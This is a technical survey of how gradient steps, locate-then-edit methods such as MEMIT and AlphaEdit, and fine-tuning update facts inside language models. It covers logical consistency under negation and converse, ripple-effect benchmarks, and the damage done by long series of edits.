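The converse of a statement swaps the two things it relates and adjusts the relation to match. For example, the converse of "Ann is a parent of Ben" is "Ben is a child of Ann". The two are true in exactly the same circumstances, so every update should change their scores equally. For the same reason, they must have the same gradient. Chang and colleagues call these two requirements logical equivariance.

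They also require statements not related in either way to have linearly independent gradients, which means no gradient is a weighted sum of the others. A trainer can then change one fact without changing the rest. Without this condition, a model could pass even if its confidence in all the facts it knew rose and fell together.

### Facts and their negations in three models

The cosine of the angle between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Chang and colleagues measured it for 410 facts and their negations. For example, they compared the gradient of the log-probability of "Paris" after "The capital of France is" with the gradient after "The capital of France is not". To save computing time, they used only the weights in the last block of layers and in the output layer, which turns the network's activity into word probabilities.

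| Model | Average cosine | Change in the negation's score when the fact's score rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Required by logic | −1 | −1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.85 | +0.85 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.86 | +0.86 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.62 | +0.62 |

The last column assumes that both gradients have the same length, L. Adding η times φ_q to the weights changes the score of q by ηL² and the score of its negation by ηL² times the cosine between the gradients. So if the score of q rises by 1, the score of its negation changes by the cosine. If the negation's gradient were twice as long, its score would rise by 1.7 instead of 0.85 in Qwen3-4B.

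A step that raises the fact's score by 0.1 makes "Paris" about 10.5% more probable after "The capital of France is" and about 8.9% more probable after "The capital of France is not". The larger Qwen3 model did no better than the smaller one.

*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had reported a similar pattern in older models. When a model was edited to make Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, it also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The more an edit raised the likelihood of the new fact, the more it raised the likelihood of the negated sentence. The abstract links such failures to very low similarity between gradients, but the paper's analysis of negation reports very high similarity, which fits the behaviour better. Low similarity instead keeps an edit from spreading to statements that should change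 with it. In a model that handles Chinese and English, the gradients for the same fact in the two languages were almost perpendicular, and edits made in one language mostly did not carry over to the other.

The cosines may exaggerate how badly the models handle negation. The probability of "Paris" after "is not" doesn't exactly measure the model's confidence that Paris is not the capital, because the sentence can continue in many other ways. The output layer also has weights specific to the word "Paris", and raising them makes the word more probable after almost any text. Unrelated sentences that end in "Paris" might therefore have fairly similar gradients too. A better test might ask the model whether Paris is the capital and whether it is not, and compare the gradients for "yes" against "no". Still, the completions that Qin and colleagues observed show that the problem can affect a model's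 answers.

### Gradients that would handle negation and converse

In the first theorem of *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, Chang and colleagues prove that each gradient must be a sum of products to meet these requirements. In each product, one factor depends only on the pair of things and the other only on the relation. Negation reverses the sign of the relation's factor and leaves the pair's factor unchanged. The theorem relies on the fact that logic does not depend on names, so "not" works the same way if we exchange Ann and Ben for any other two people.

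The second theorem adds the converse and divides the products into two kinds. Taking the converse leaves both factors of a symmetric product unchanged. In an antisymmetric product, it changes the sign of both factors, so the signs cancel.

A gradient with one symmetric product and one antisymmetric product illustrates this. Let the symmetric factors be 2 for the pair Ann and Ben and 2 for "parent". Let the antisymmetric factors be 2 for the pair in that order and 3 for "parent".

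| Statement | Symmetric part | Antisymmetric part | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is a parent of Ben | 2 × 2 | 2 × 3 | (4, 6) |
| Ben is a child of Ann | 2 × 2 | (−2) × (−3) | (4, 6) |
| Ann is not a parent of Ben | 2 × (−2) | 2 × (−3) | (−4, −6) |
| Ben is a parent of Ann | 2 × 2 | (−2) × 3 | (4, −6) |

The converse has the same gradient as the original statement, and the negation has the opposite one. The last statement, which reverses the roles, has a gradient that is neither the same nor opposite, so an update can still change it separately. A network could therefore satisfy both requirements in principle, although the cosines suggest that current models do not.

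*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) uses a similar change of sign. It assumes that a one-layer model represents "wife" as the negative of "husband", and proves that adding a certain kind of training data can then help the model answer reversed questions. Ordinary language models often fail at such questions. After learning that the capital of France is Paris, a model may be unable to say which country has Paris as its capital, a failure researchers call the reversal curse.

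How well a step carries over to the converse depends partly on the design of the model. Most language models learn to predict the next word, but a masked diffusion model learns to fill in blanks using the text on both sides. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, 2026) trained small one-layer models of both types on pairs of symbols that always came in the same order. On reversed pairs, the next-word model got 0% right and the diffusion model got between 34% and 56%, depending on the length of the text.

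Jeon and colleagues explain the difference with the same first-order formula. Their diffusion model has a single place for storing how strongly one word supports another, whichever comes first. Word order affects only how strongly the model uses that evidence. A gradient step on the forward statement therefore strengthens evidence that the reversed question also uses. The cosine between the two gradients stayed positive throughout training, which is enough for some of what the model learns to carry over even if the gradients differ. The cosine was also positive in LLaDA, a large diffusion model.

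A model that can state a fact in both directions may still store each direction separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested models trained to fill in blanks and found little evidence of a single representation of each fact. Their measurements are consistent with separate entries for the forward and reverse directions.

### Why "and" does not fit

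The third theorem concerns composition, which chains relations together. For example, Ann is a grandparent of Cy if someone is both her child and Cy's parent. If only Ben could be that person, "Ann is a grandparent of Cy" is equivalent to "Ann is a parent of Ben and Ben is a parent of Cy". A model that handles composition must therefore at least handle "and".

Chang and colleagues require the gradient of "p and q" to depend only on the gradients of p and q. The order of p and q must not matter, and "p and p" must have the same gradient as p. They also assume "kernel stability", which means that if a weighted sum of gradients is zero, it must stay zero when "and q" is added to every statement in the sum. They argue that no small update can affect a combination whose gradients add up to zero, so adding "and q" should not allow an update to affect it.

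These requirements conflict with the one for negation. The contradiction "p and not-p" shows why:

1. By the rule for negation, the gradients of p and not-p add up to zero.
2. Add "and p" to both statements. The gradients of "p and p" and "not-p and p" must also add up to zero. The first is φ_p, so the contradiction has the gradient −φ_p.
3. Add "and not-p" to both statements instead. The gradients of "p and not-p" and "not-p and not-p" must add up to zero. The second is −φ_p, so the contradiction has the gradient φ_p.
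4. So φ_p = −φ_p, which is possible only if φ_p is zero. In that case, no small update can change the score of p at all.

Chang and colleagues reach the same conclusion by proving that "and" would have to work like multiplication, where the product of two negatives is positive. The gradient of "not-p and not-p" would then be the same as the gradient of p.

Relaxing the rule for negation does not help much. Suppose the gradient of not-p misses −φ_p by a fraction ε of its length, and let M be the most by which the "and" operation can magnify the gradients it combines. The requirements are then compatible only if

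ε × (1 + 2M + Mε) ≥ 2.

The error must be at least 56% when M = 1 and at least about 9% when M = 10, but with M = 10 the operation could also magnify small errors in its inputs tenfold.

Kernel stability is the weak point, because ordinary probabilities violate it. Let p be "the parcel will arrive on Wednesday" and q be "the parcel left Lyon". Suppose each has a probability of 0.5 and they are independent, so that "p and q" and "not-p and q" each have a probability of 0.25. A clearer photograph of the label then raises the probability of q to 0.6 but gives no information about p. The probabilities of p and not-p still add up to 1, as the rule for negation requires, but "p and q" and "not-p and q" both rise to 0.3. Kernel stability would require these two changes to cancel out. Instead they correctly add up to 0.1, the increase in the probability of q, because the two statements together cover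 every way q can be true.

The theorem rules out one fixed method of working out the gradient of "p and q" from the gradients of p and q. Even a perfectly coherent reasoner would fail this test, because the effect of an update on "p and q" also depends on how probable the two statements already are and how they are connected, which their gradients alone do not determine. The theorem therefore doesn't show that small steps must make a system's beliefs incoherent.

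### Implications

Chang and colleagues do not discuss implication, but one can infer how their rules would apply to it. In classical logic, "if p then q" is equivalent to "not (p and not-q)". By kernel stability, "p and not-q" has the opposite gradient to "p and q", and the outer "not" reverses it again. "If p then q" would therefore have the same gradient as "p and q", and by the same reasoning, so would "if q then p".

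A step that taught a model "if the parcel left Lyon, it will arrive on Wednesday" would then teach it equally strongly that the parcel did leave Lyon. That is clearly wrong, so we should not expect a rule of this kind to extend updates to their implications. But this argument, like the third theorem, depends on kernel stability, so some other kind of small update might still handle implications properly.

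A model may also infer q from p without accepting "if p then q" as a statement. The first-order formula uses an inner product, which is the same in either order. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) points out that training on one example therefore affects a second as much as training on the second affects the first. But implication isn't symmetric, since being a penguin implies being a bird and not the reverse.

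This symmetry is less of a problem than it seems, because a reasoner who follows the laws of probability shows the same symmetry on a logarithmic scale. Suppose that 20% of the animals in a zoo are birds and 1% are penguins. Learning that an animal is a penguin raises the probability that it is a bird from 20% to 100%, and learning that it is a bird raises the probability that it is a penguin from 1% to 5%. Both probabilities rise by a factor of five, but the resulting beliefs differ because the starting probabilities were different.

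### Ways round the result

Chang and colleagues deliberately chose a strong condition, requiring it to hold for every small update. Propagation is still possible in a model that fails the condition, but it is not guaranteed. Nobody seems to have published a reply to the theorems yet, though other research is relevant to several ways around them.

One way is to choose the direction of the update. Suppose the gradients of q and its negation have equal lengths and a cosine of 0.85. An editor can raise q by 1 and lower its negation by 1 by moving the weights along φ_q − φ_not-q. Because the two gradients largely cancel out, this step must be about 3.7 times as long as a plain step that raises q by 1. A longer step may disturb more unrelated facts, and it sooner leaves the range where the formula is accurate. The editor must also know in advance which consequences to include. Chang and colleagues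 add that safe directions are hard to find when a model stores many facts in the same weights, and that further training may change which directions are safe.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) takes this approach by optimising a fact together with its neighbours. It uses the cosine between gradients to analyse why some edits spread better than others. It also warns that an edit is more likely to cause damage when many facts that should stay the same are close to the edited one.

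Taking many steps may also help, because the gradients can change along the way. If they hardly change, a whole round of fine-tuning has much the same limits as a single step. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) models fine-tuning by keeping the gradients fixed at their initial values, so these limits apply where that model is accurate.

*Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that updates can spread correctly to related facts in some networks. The researchers trained language models from scratch on 1,000 invented families, withholding the "father" and "mother" facts for half of them. Some of the models learned to infer the missing facts, but only with enough weight decay, which keeps weights small during training. The researchers then fine-tuned one layer at a time until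 the model named a different husband for a woman. Models that had learned to infer the missing facts usually also updated the new husband's wife and the children's father, while the others almost always failed to.

In the successful models, each family relation corresponded to a matrix (a table of numbers). Flipping the matrix for "husband" gave roughly the one for "wife", and multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" gave roughly the one for "father". The more clearly a model had this structure, the better its edits spread (R² = 0.939). These results are consistent with the third theorem, because the edits could take many steps and only had to work in the directions that training happened to take. Kim and colleagues did not test negation, and they leave open whether large models trained on ordinary text have such a structure.

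A model can also work out a consequence when asked, so the update doesn't have to change a stored answer. Suppose a model answers "Who is Ann's grandchild?" by looking up Ann's child and then that person's child. Changing the first entry then changes the answer automatically. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) tests this by editing the first fact in such a chain and checking whether the answer to the two-step question changes to match. It finds that this depends on whether the model has an addressable memory, from which it can look up individual facts.

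Written reasoning can have a similar effect. Jeon and colleagues note that strong models can often infer a reversed fact when the original is in their context, even if they cannot retrieve the reversed fact from their weights. After a gradient step whose effect does not spread to related statements, such a model may no longer give a consequence immediately, but it may still be able to derive it in writing.

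## Editing one fact inside a language model

Locate-then-edit methods, which researchers have been developing since 2022, can correct a single fact in a language model without taking gradient steps on the weights. They find layers where the model seems to store the fact and calculate the weight change with a formula. The edited model usually gives the new answer, but it is much less reliable at drawing inferences from it, and a long series of edits can destroy other knowledge.

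### A layer as a table of keys and values

Editing methods represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Chrome, was developed by, Google". The main example in *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) is an edit that replaces Google with Apple.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Part of each layer multiplies a list of numbers, k, by a weight matrix W to produce another list, v. Editors treat W as a lookup table. The key k represents the subject, and the value v = Wk contains what the model has stored about it. The edit then takes three steps:

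1. Find the key. The editor runs the model on texts that mention Chrome and records the numbers that reach W at the last piece of the name, "rome". Averaging over texts with different openings makes the key depend less on context.
2. Find the new value. The editor searches for an addition to the model's activity at that point that makes "Apple" a likely continuation of "Chrome was developed by". This search uses gradient descent but leaves the weights alone. It gives a target value v\*.
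3. Calculate a weight change Δ for which (W + Δ)k = v\*.

The smallest such change also affects other subjects. If Chrome's value must change by r = v\* − v, the value for any other key k′ changes by r × (k·k′)/(k·k), where k is Chrome's key and the dot is the inner product. Suppose Chrome's key is (1, 0) and Firefox's is (0.6, 0.8). Then Firefox's value changes by 0.6 × r, and the model may start to associate Firefox with Apple.

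MEMIT, a widely used method that can edit many facts at once, limits this damage by choosing the Δ that minimises

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖².

K₁ and V₁ contain the keys and new values of the edited facts. K₀ and V₀ contain the keys and existing values of a sample of facts to protect. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared entries. The first term is the error on the new facts and the second is the damage to the old ones, so the result is a compromise between storing the new facts and preserving the old ones.

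### Which answers should change

Early tests of editing checked whether the model gave the new answer, whether it still gave it when the question was reworded, and whether unrelated answers stayed the same. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) added tests of the edit's consequences, which they call ripple effects. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six criteria, which they illustrate with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

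| Criterion | Question after the edit | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Changes to Prince, because being siblings is mutual |
| Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Changes to include Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Changes to include Carminowe, because Prince founded it |
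| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Changes to include Carminowe, because this is Prince's full name |
| Preservation | Who else is Prince's sibling? | Still Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | Stays the same |

Other edits have many more consequences. If Rome moved from Italy to France, the Colosseum would be in France too, and people in Rome might speak another language. The benchmark therefore tests only facts within two links of the edited one.

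RippleEdits contains about 5,000 edits. Some add facts that had recently entered the database Wikidata, while others replace a true answer with a false one of the same type, such as Paris with London. In 2023, Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on five models. The methods usually changed the target fact but did poorly on most of the criteria. Larger models handled the consequences better, and edits to well-known subjects caused more logical errors. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked best.

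Newer methods are better at protecting other facts but only slightly better at handling logical consequences. Park and colleagues compared two of them, AlphaEdit and their own SUIT, with the older MEMIT on 100 single edits to facts about popular subjects, where a perfect score is 1. Both newer methods build on MEMIT and restrict the weight change further.

| Criterion | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
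|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Compositionality I | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Compositionality II | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Subject aliasing | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Preservation | 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Relation specificity | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The zeros probably result from where these methods put the new fact. They attach it to the key that the model produces in one of the early layers when it reads "Prince". The question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't contain that name, so the model first has to infer that the founder is Prince, and it may do so only in layers after the edited ones.

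These failures do not prove link loss, because RippleEdits tests whether a premise that an editor has put into the weights leads to new conclusions. A test for link loss would state the premise in the prompt both before and after the edit and check whether the model still drew the same conclusion. A model may fail RippleEdits because the edit only taught it to complete one sentence differently, without making it treat the premise as true. Stating the fact in the prompt succeeded, which suggests that the models could make many of these inferences all along.

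*ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examined the role of intermediate facts in these failures, using a variant of MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights. Adding the intermediate facts to the question raised the combined score on the two kinds of composition from 33% to 68%. The model can therefore use the edited fact as a premise if it does not have to recall the other premise. But the score on logical generalization rose only from 19% to 33%, and it stayed at about 19% on questions whose intermediate facts the model already knew. Ignorance of those facts therefore does not explain most of the failures. This fits the finding that a single gradient step need not carry over to related statements. However, the questions call for an immediate completion, and a model might do better if it could reason in writing first.

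### Testing consequences with mined rules

In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) generate such tests automatically. They collect facts related to each edit from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, and use a program called AMIE3 to look for regularities in them. A language model then turns the resulting rules into questions. They apply this method to questions from two existing benchmarks, 831 from MLaKE and 961 from MQuAKE, and edit three sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

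Their scores measure how many words the model's answer shares with the expected one, on a scale from 0 to 100. On MLaKE, fine-tuning GPT-2 Large scored 24.6 on the edited facts and 0.5 on their consequences, the largest gap they report. ROME, a locate-then-edit method from 2022, scored 16.4 and 8.7 on GPT-2 Medium.

These numbers are weak evidence about inference because the models had often failed to learn the premise, as their low scores on the edited facts show. A third method, which changes individual units in the network, scored 1.3 on the edited facts and 14.3 on their supposed consequences. Since its edits hardly took effect, the model was probably answering from what it already knew. Some of the rules are also odd. According to one, if two database entries have the same picture, one entry is the main topic of the other. The question generated with this rule asks for Carl Sagan's occupation.

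Even the paper's main example uses an invalid rule. It changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian and requires the model to change her husband's nationality as well. Spouses often share a nationality, but one can change citizenship without the other, so a model that leaves the husband British has not violated inferential stability.

### Correct answers that turn wrong

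An update can also damage a model's knowledge of facts that nobody meant to change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, measured this with FactProp, a network of 432,562 facts about 100,015 people, places and things. Two facts are linked if they share a person, place or thing. The researchers gave a model a false claim, such as that the capital of France is Lyon, then tested it on facts one to five links away that it had previously answered correctly.

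They made these changes by fine-tuning rather than with a locate-then-edit method. For each false fact, they trained the model on 150 questions and answers about it, mixed with 500 others to limit side effects. They tested four open models with 2 to 31 billion weights, three from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family. Across about 139,000 pairs of a changed fact and a tested one, roughly 36% of the answers that had been correct became wrong.

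Correct answers became wrong at a much higher rate in Qwen3.5-9B. In one experiment, it lost 94% of its correct answers one link away from the edited fact and 75% of those five links away. The smallest model was damaged least. Confusion between similar names explained little of the damage, because very similar names made up less than 1% of the pairs.

Facts with popular answers were the most vulnerable in all four models. If many facts in the network have the answer "France", a correct answer of "France" is more likely to become wrong than an answer that occurs only once. The researchers therefore added a training penalty for changing the model's responses on a small set of popular facts. This reduced the average rate in Qwen3.5-9B from 80% to 68%, while protecting randomly chosen facts reduced it to 75%. With 100 updates at once from a version of MQuAKE, protecting popular facts reduced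 the rate from 90% to 41%.

It is less clear that the errors spread from fact to fact. If they did, we would expect their rate to fall steeply with distance from the edit, but in Qwen3.5-9B it fell only from 80% at two links to 75% at five. The update may have damaged the model's recall of facts more generally. The researchers tested 50 unrelated questions to detect a general collapse, but damage can be widespread without being total. They also scored answers against the original facts, so a few of the changes counted as errors close to the edit may be correct consequences of it.

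Most of these errors are premise loss. A model that can no longer recall which country a city is in cannot work out the city's currency, even if it can still name the currency when given the country.

### What AlphaEdit guarantees

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replace MEMIT's compromise with a constraint. They take the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as K₀ and look for directions that none of these keys use. A projection matrix P then removes every part of the weight change that would act along any other direction. Since PK₀ = 0,

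(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ = V₀.

The layer therefore gives exactly the same values for all the protected keys as it did before.

In the example with two-number keys, suppose Firefox's key (0.6, 0.8) is protected. The edit can then act only along the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6). Giving Chrome its new value this way changes the value for any key (a, b) by (a − 0.75b) × r. This is r for Chrome, as required, and (0.6 − 0.6) × r = 0 for Firefox. But the value for a third browser outside the sample, with the key (0, 1), changes by −0.75 × r, whereas the unprotected edit would have left it unchanged. Real keys have thousands of numbers, so there is more room to avoid such collisions, but the protection doesn't guarantee that facts outside the sample stay the same.

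In the researchers' test, Llama-3-8B received 2,000 successive edits. It then gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. On facts about similar subjects that should have stayed the same, it scored 89.5% before editing, 67.9% after AlphaEdit and 51.6% after MEMIT.

The guarantee protects stored associations but covers derivations only in a limited way. If processing a text involves only protected keys, the model's whole computation stays the same, including any inference it makes. But a derivation from the new fact involves the edited key, and the guarantee doesn't ensure that later layers will combine the new value with any other information stored in the model.

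The projection can even work against a correct inference. Suppose an editor moves Rome to France, and "the Colosseum is in Italy" is one of the protected facts. The projection leaves the layer's value for the Colosseum unchanged, so the model will tend to keep placing the Colosseum in Italy. The delivery program had the same fault when it kept "Wednesday" in its notes after learning that the parcel had left from Lille. To avoid this, an editor would have to know in advance which facts the edit should change and remove them all from the protected sample.

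### How the protection leaks

The equation holds only if there are directions that no protected key uses. With 100,000 keys and far fewer directions, there are usually none, so Fang and colleagues treat directions that the keys use only slightly as unused. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that each edit then changes the protected values a little. A 0.1% change to a value is negligible, but a thousand such changes in the same direction add up to 100%.

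They measured this leakage over 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. It kept growing and was often larger than with MEMIT, which has no such guarantee. They propose keeping the projection but restoring MEMIT's penalty for damaging old facts. *EvoEdit* (2025) also found that AlphaEdit's protection of earlier edits weakens as edits accumulate, and it updates the projection as editing proceeds.

Researchers had noticed that including the keys of earlier edits in the calculation preserves the model's general abilities as well as those edits. Liu and colleagues also explain why this happens. Including the keys keeps each new edit out of the directions that earlier edits used, so the changes overlap less. They prove that the total change to the weights is then smaller, as long as the edits do not point in opposite directions.

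Merging edited models can also break the protection. In *FedAlphaEdit*, Sugawara and Okada (2026) consider hospitals or banks that each edit their own copy of a model and then combine the results without sharing the edits. Plain averaging preserves the guarantee, but a rule that weights each copy's changes differently in different directions can turn a safe change into an unsafe one. With 5,000 edits from ten participants, up to 14% of the merged change lay outside the safe directions. The share of successful edits fell from 97% to 80%. Sugawara and Okada derive weights that match AlphaEdit's formula and largely solve the problem.

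The measured damage depends on the test. Park and colleagues used AlphaEdit to make 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, then checked whether the model had kept facts about similar subjects. It kept 73% of them when it only had to rank the old answer above the newly inserted one, but 31% when it had to produce the old answer. With edits made one at a time, the second figure fell to 17%.

They trace much of this to the keys. Chrome's key contains features specific to Chrome and others that many names share, such as being a proper noun. Under AlphaEdit, 81% of the change that reached similar subjects came through shared features. SUIT removes these features from the key before calculating the edit, which reduced that share to 2%. It also restricts the change in the value to two directions, one tied to the old answer and one to the new. Together, the two restrictions raised the 31% to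 74%. After 5,000 edits, however, SUIT preserved only 20% and AlphaEdit 13%.

### Thousands of edits

*More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared editing methods over series of 17,000 to 20,000 edits. With AlphaEdit, Mistral-7B scored zero on all four datasets, both on the new facts and on the ones that should have stayed the same. Llama-3-8B learned 86% of the new facts in one dataset but only 5% in another.

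Two editors, RLEdit and UltraEdit, held up much better. Both use a step that Ma and colleagues call lifelong normalization. For each edit, both methods calculate the direction in which the layer's output would have to move. They keep a running average of these directions and of how much the directions vary. Before changing the weights, they subtract the average from the new direction and divide the result by the typical variation.

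Suppose, as a simplification, that each edit pushes the weights one unit in a direction common to all edits and one unit in its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. After 10,000 edits, the common pushes add up to 10,000 units, while the individual ones add up to only √10,000 = 100 units because they are perpendicular. Subtracting the average removes the common push. Ma and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the size of each update stays bounded and unrelated updates become nearly perpendicular. Their measurements support one of these assumptions, that the average direction changes more and more slowly as editing continues.

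Early edits can help later ones, because they make the running average more accurate. Models that received a whole series of edits did better on the second half than models that received only that half. The researchers' own editor, StableEdit, therefore starts with some practice edits, and it also corrects for directions that tend to vary together. After 500,000 edits, Llama-3-8B gave 72% of the new answers correctly. The researchers also ran a series of two million edits.

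Normalization largely solves the problem of keeping thousands of separate facts in one network, but it does little to make the model reason from them. After 20,000 edits with StableEdit, Mistral-7B got 79% of the edited facts right but only 37% of the questions that required several steps of reasoning. Without normalization, the edits had almost no effect, and the model still got 30% of those questions right, so the edits had added about seven percentage points.

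### Editing without an agreed standard

All these tests assume that somebody knows what the model should believe after the edit. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that this is often unknown, because editing a model is a form of belief revision and philosophers have not agreed on how rational belief revision works. The paper lists 12 open problems.

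A new fact may be compatible with several different worlds. If an editor makes a model believe that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, the edit doesn't determine whether the model should conclude that Obama is Canadian, that Trudeau is American, or that both come from another country. The puzzle about Bizet and Verdi has the same form. Hase and colleagues argue that such cases are common, since most edits that deny a true fact leave open what is true instead. An edit denying that the British prime minister lives at 10 Downing Street, for example, doesn't specify where the prime minister does live.

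The right conclusion also depends on what the model already believes. Suppose someone has seen every object in the world but one, and all the ravens among them were black. If the last object is a green apple, it follows that all ravens are black. If billions of objects remain unseen, the same apple is hardly any evidence for that conclusion. A tester therefore needs to know the model's background beliefs before calling its conclusion irrational. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier work on editing that had checked those beliefs.

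Another problem with an edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" is that it comes with no source or evidence, and a sensible person would want both before believing it. It is also unclear why a small amount of training on one sentence should cause anything like belief revision in a model that has never learned to revise its beliefs. A model that imitates many speakers may not have a single set of beliefs to revise.

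Hase and colleagues then construct a case in which the right answer is known. They generate noisy sentences from Wikidata facts, train a language model on them from scratch, and fit a Bayesian model to the same data. After an edit, Bayesian updating gives an exact probability for every related statement, which they compare with the language model's. The comparison includes consequences that are only probable. If 80% of the people born in a certain city in the data speak French, a model that learns that Ann was born there should give "Ann speaks French" a probability of about 0.8, other things being equal. The language model's probabilities consistently diverge from the Bayesian ones, and its edits generalize poorly to related facts.

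The experiment answers part of the critique, but only for an artificial world and a small model. The critique doesn't justify the low scores on RippleEdits. It applies best to edits with open-ended consequences, such as moving Rome to France, but some edits have definite consequences. For example, if Carminowe is Prince's sibling, then Prince is Carminowe's sibling, whatever else the model has learned.

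### Editing the consequences along with the fact

If editing a fact doesn't also change the facts that follow from it, an editor can work out those consequences and insert them too. Dong and colleagues do this with ChainEdit. They search Wikidata for regularities between relations, which gives 3,120 candidate rules. They then ask the language model whether each rule is true, usually true, sometimes true, false or uncertain, and keep those rated true or usually true. This leaves about 180 rules, from which they select by hand.

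Suppose the edit is "Alice's father is Carol". ChainEdit has a rule that a person's mother is their father's spouse, so it queries the model for Carol's spouse. If the output is "Mary", ChainEdit uses an existing method such as MEMIT to insert "Alice's mother is Mary" together with the original edit.

On RippleEdits, ChainEdit raised MEMIT's logical generalization score on Llama-3-8B from 18.6% to 58.7%. The success rate of the original edits fell from 99.8% to 90%, because MEMIT works poorly when it makes several edits to the same subject at once. A variant that fixes this scored 61.5% on logical generalization, and 98.2% of the edits succeeded. On questions whose intermediate facts the model had already learned, the variant scored 71%, compared with 19.5% without ChainEdit. The rules raised MEMIT's score on composition only from 34% to 37%.

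Many of ChainEdit's rules are only usually true, as the example of Alice's mother shows, so it may insert false conclusions as facts. Some edits have more than one reasonable consequence. If Alice and Bob turn out to be siblings, they should have the same father, but the rule does not determine whether to change Alice's father or Bob's. ChainEdit can represent both options and leave the choice to the user, which is a practical answer to one of the problems Hase and colleagues describe. Dong and colleagues warn that the number of edits may grow exponentially with the number of rules.

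Like a truth maintenance system, ChainEdit uses explicit rules, but it does not record the reasons for each of the model's conclusions. If an editor later gives Carol a different spouse, the same rule can be applied starting from that change to update Alice's mother again. This works only for changes made through ChainEdit. If the model instead learns about Carol's new spouse from news articles during further training, nothing triggers the rule, and the model may keep naming Mary as Alice's mother.

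## Teaching a model new facts by further training

The more common way to teach a language model new information is to fine-tune it on text that contains it. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights without first locating where a fact is stored, so training on one subject can change weights that the model needs for others. Several recent experiments test whether a model can reason with what it learned this way, and whether it still can after learning something else.

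### Twenty facts in a row

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught small Qwen3 models twenty invented facts, one after another. Most of the facts contradict what the models had already learned. One is that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. After teaching each fact, they merged the changes into the weights, so they taught the next fact to a model that all the earlier ones had altered.

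The experiment compared two kinds of training data. Repeated statement training uses the same sentence in two fixed formats. Varied example training uses 24 different texts: rewordings of the fact, questions and answers about it, descriptions of a consequence, and contrasts with the common belief it contradicts. The models then answered five types of question that had not appeared in training.

| Type | Question | Required answer |
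|---|---|---|
| Recall | What is Zorvathine's phase behaviour? | It melts below −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What happens to it below −10 °C? | It melts |
| Application | How would you turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid? | Cool it below −10 °C |
| Composition | Could you store liquid nitrogen in a vessel made of Zorvathine? | No, the vessel would melt in the cold |
| Counterfactual | How does it respond to cooling, unlike an ordinary metal? | It melts |

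Two other language models graded the answers by a strict and a lenient standard. The strict standard requires the conclusion that the question asks for, while the lenient one also accepts an answer that only states the relevant fact. For example, a model that answers the question about the vessel by saying only that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C passes the lenient standard but fails the strict one. The gap between the two scores measures how often a model states the relevant fact without drawing the conclusion.

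Right after learning a single fact from repeated statements, the models scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher on the lenient standard than on the strict one. With varied examples, the gap was only 3 or 4 points. Training eight times as long on the repeated sentence did not consistently improve results on the last three types of question.

Varying the wording of a fact was enough to make it much more usable. When O'Neill and colleagues used 24 examples that only restated the fact or asked for it, the gap still shrank from 27.4 to 5.4 points. This set left out the examples that describe consequences, which might have given away the conclusions.

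The model could never draw these conclusions from the stored fact, so this is not link loss, and the same is true of the edited facts in RippleEdits. Yet the original model answered 91% of the questions correctly, by the lenient standard, when the fact was in its prompt. A model may thus be able to reason from a premise in its prompt but not from the same premise stored in its weights.

### What happened to the earlier facts

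After the twentieth fact, O'Neill and colleagues tested the models on the first nineteen, grading strictly and leaving out the counterfactual questions. The model trained on repeated statements got 1% right, compared with 46% for the model trained on varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

They also tried distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the word probabilities of a "teacher". The teacher was the model before it learned the latest fact, with that fact added to its prompt. Distillation preserved 13% when the student trained on answers the teacher had written in advance, and 27% to 31% when it trained on its own answers. Direct training on varied examples did better than either.

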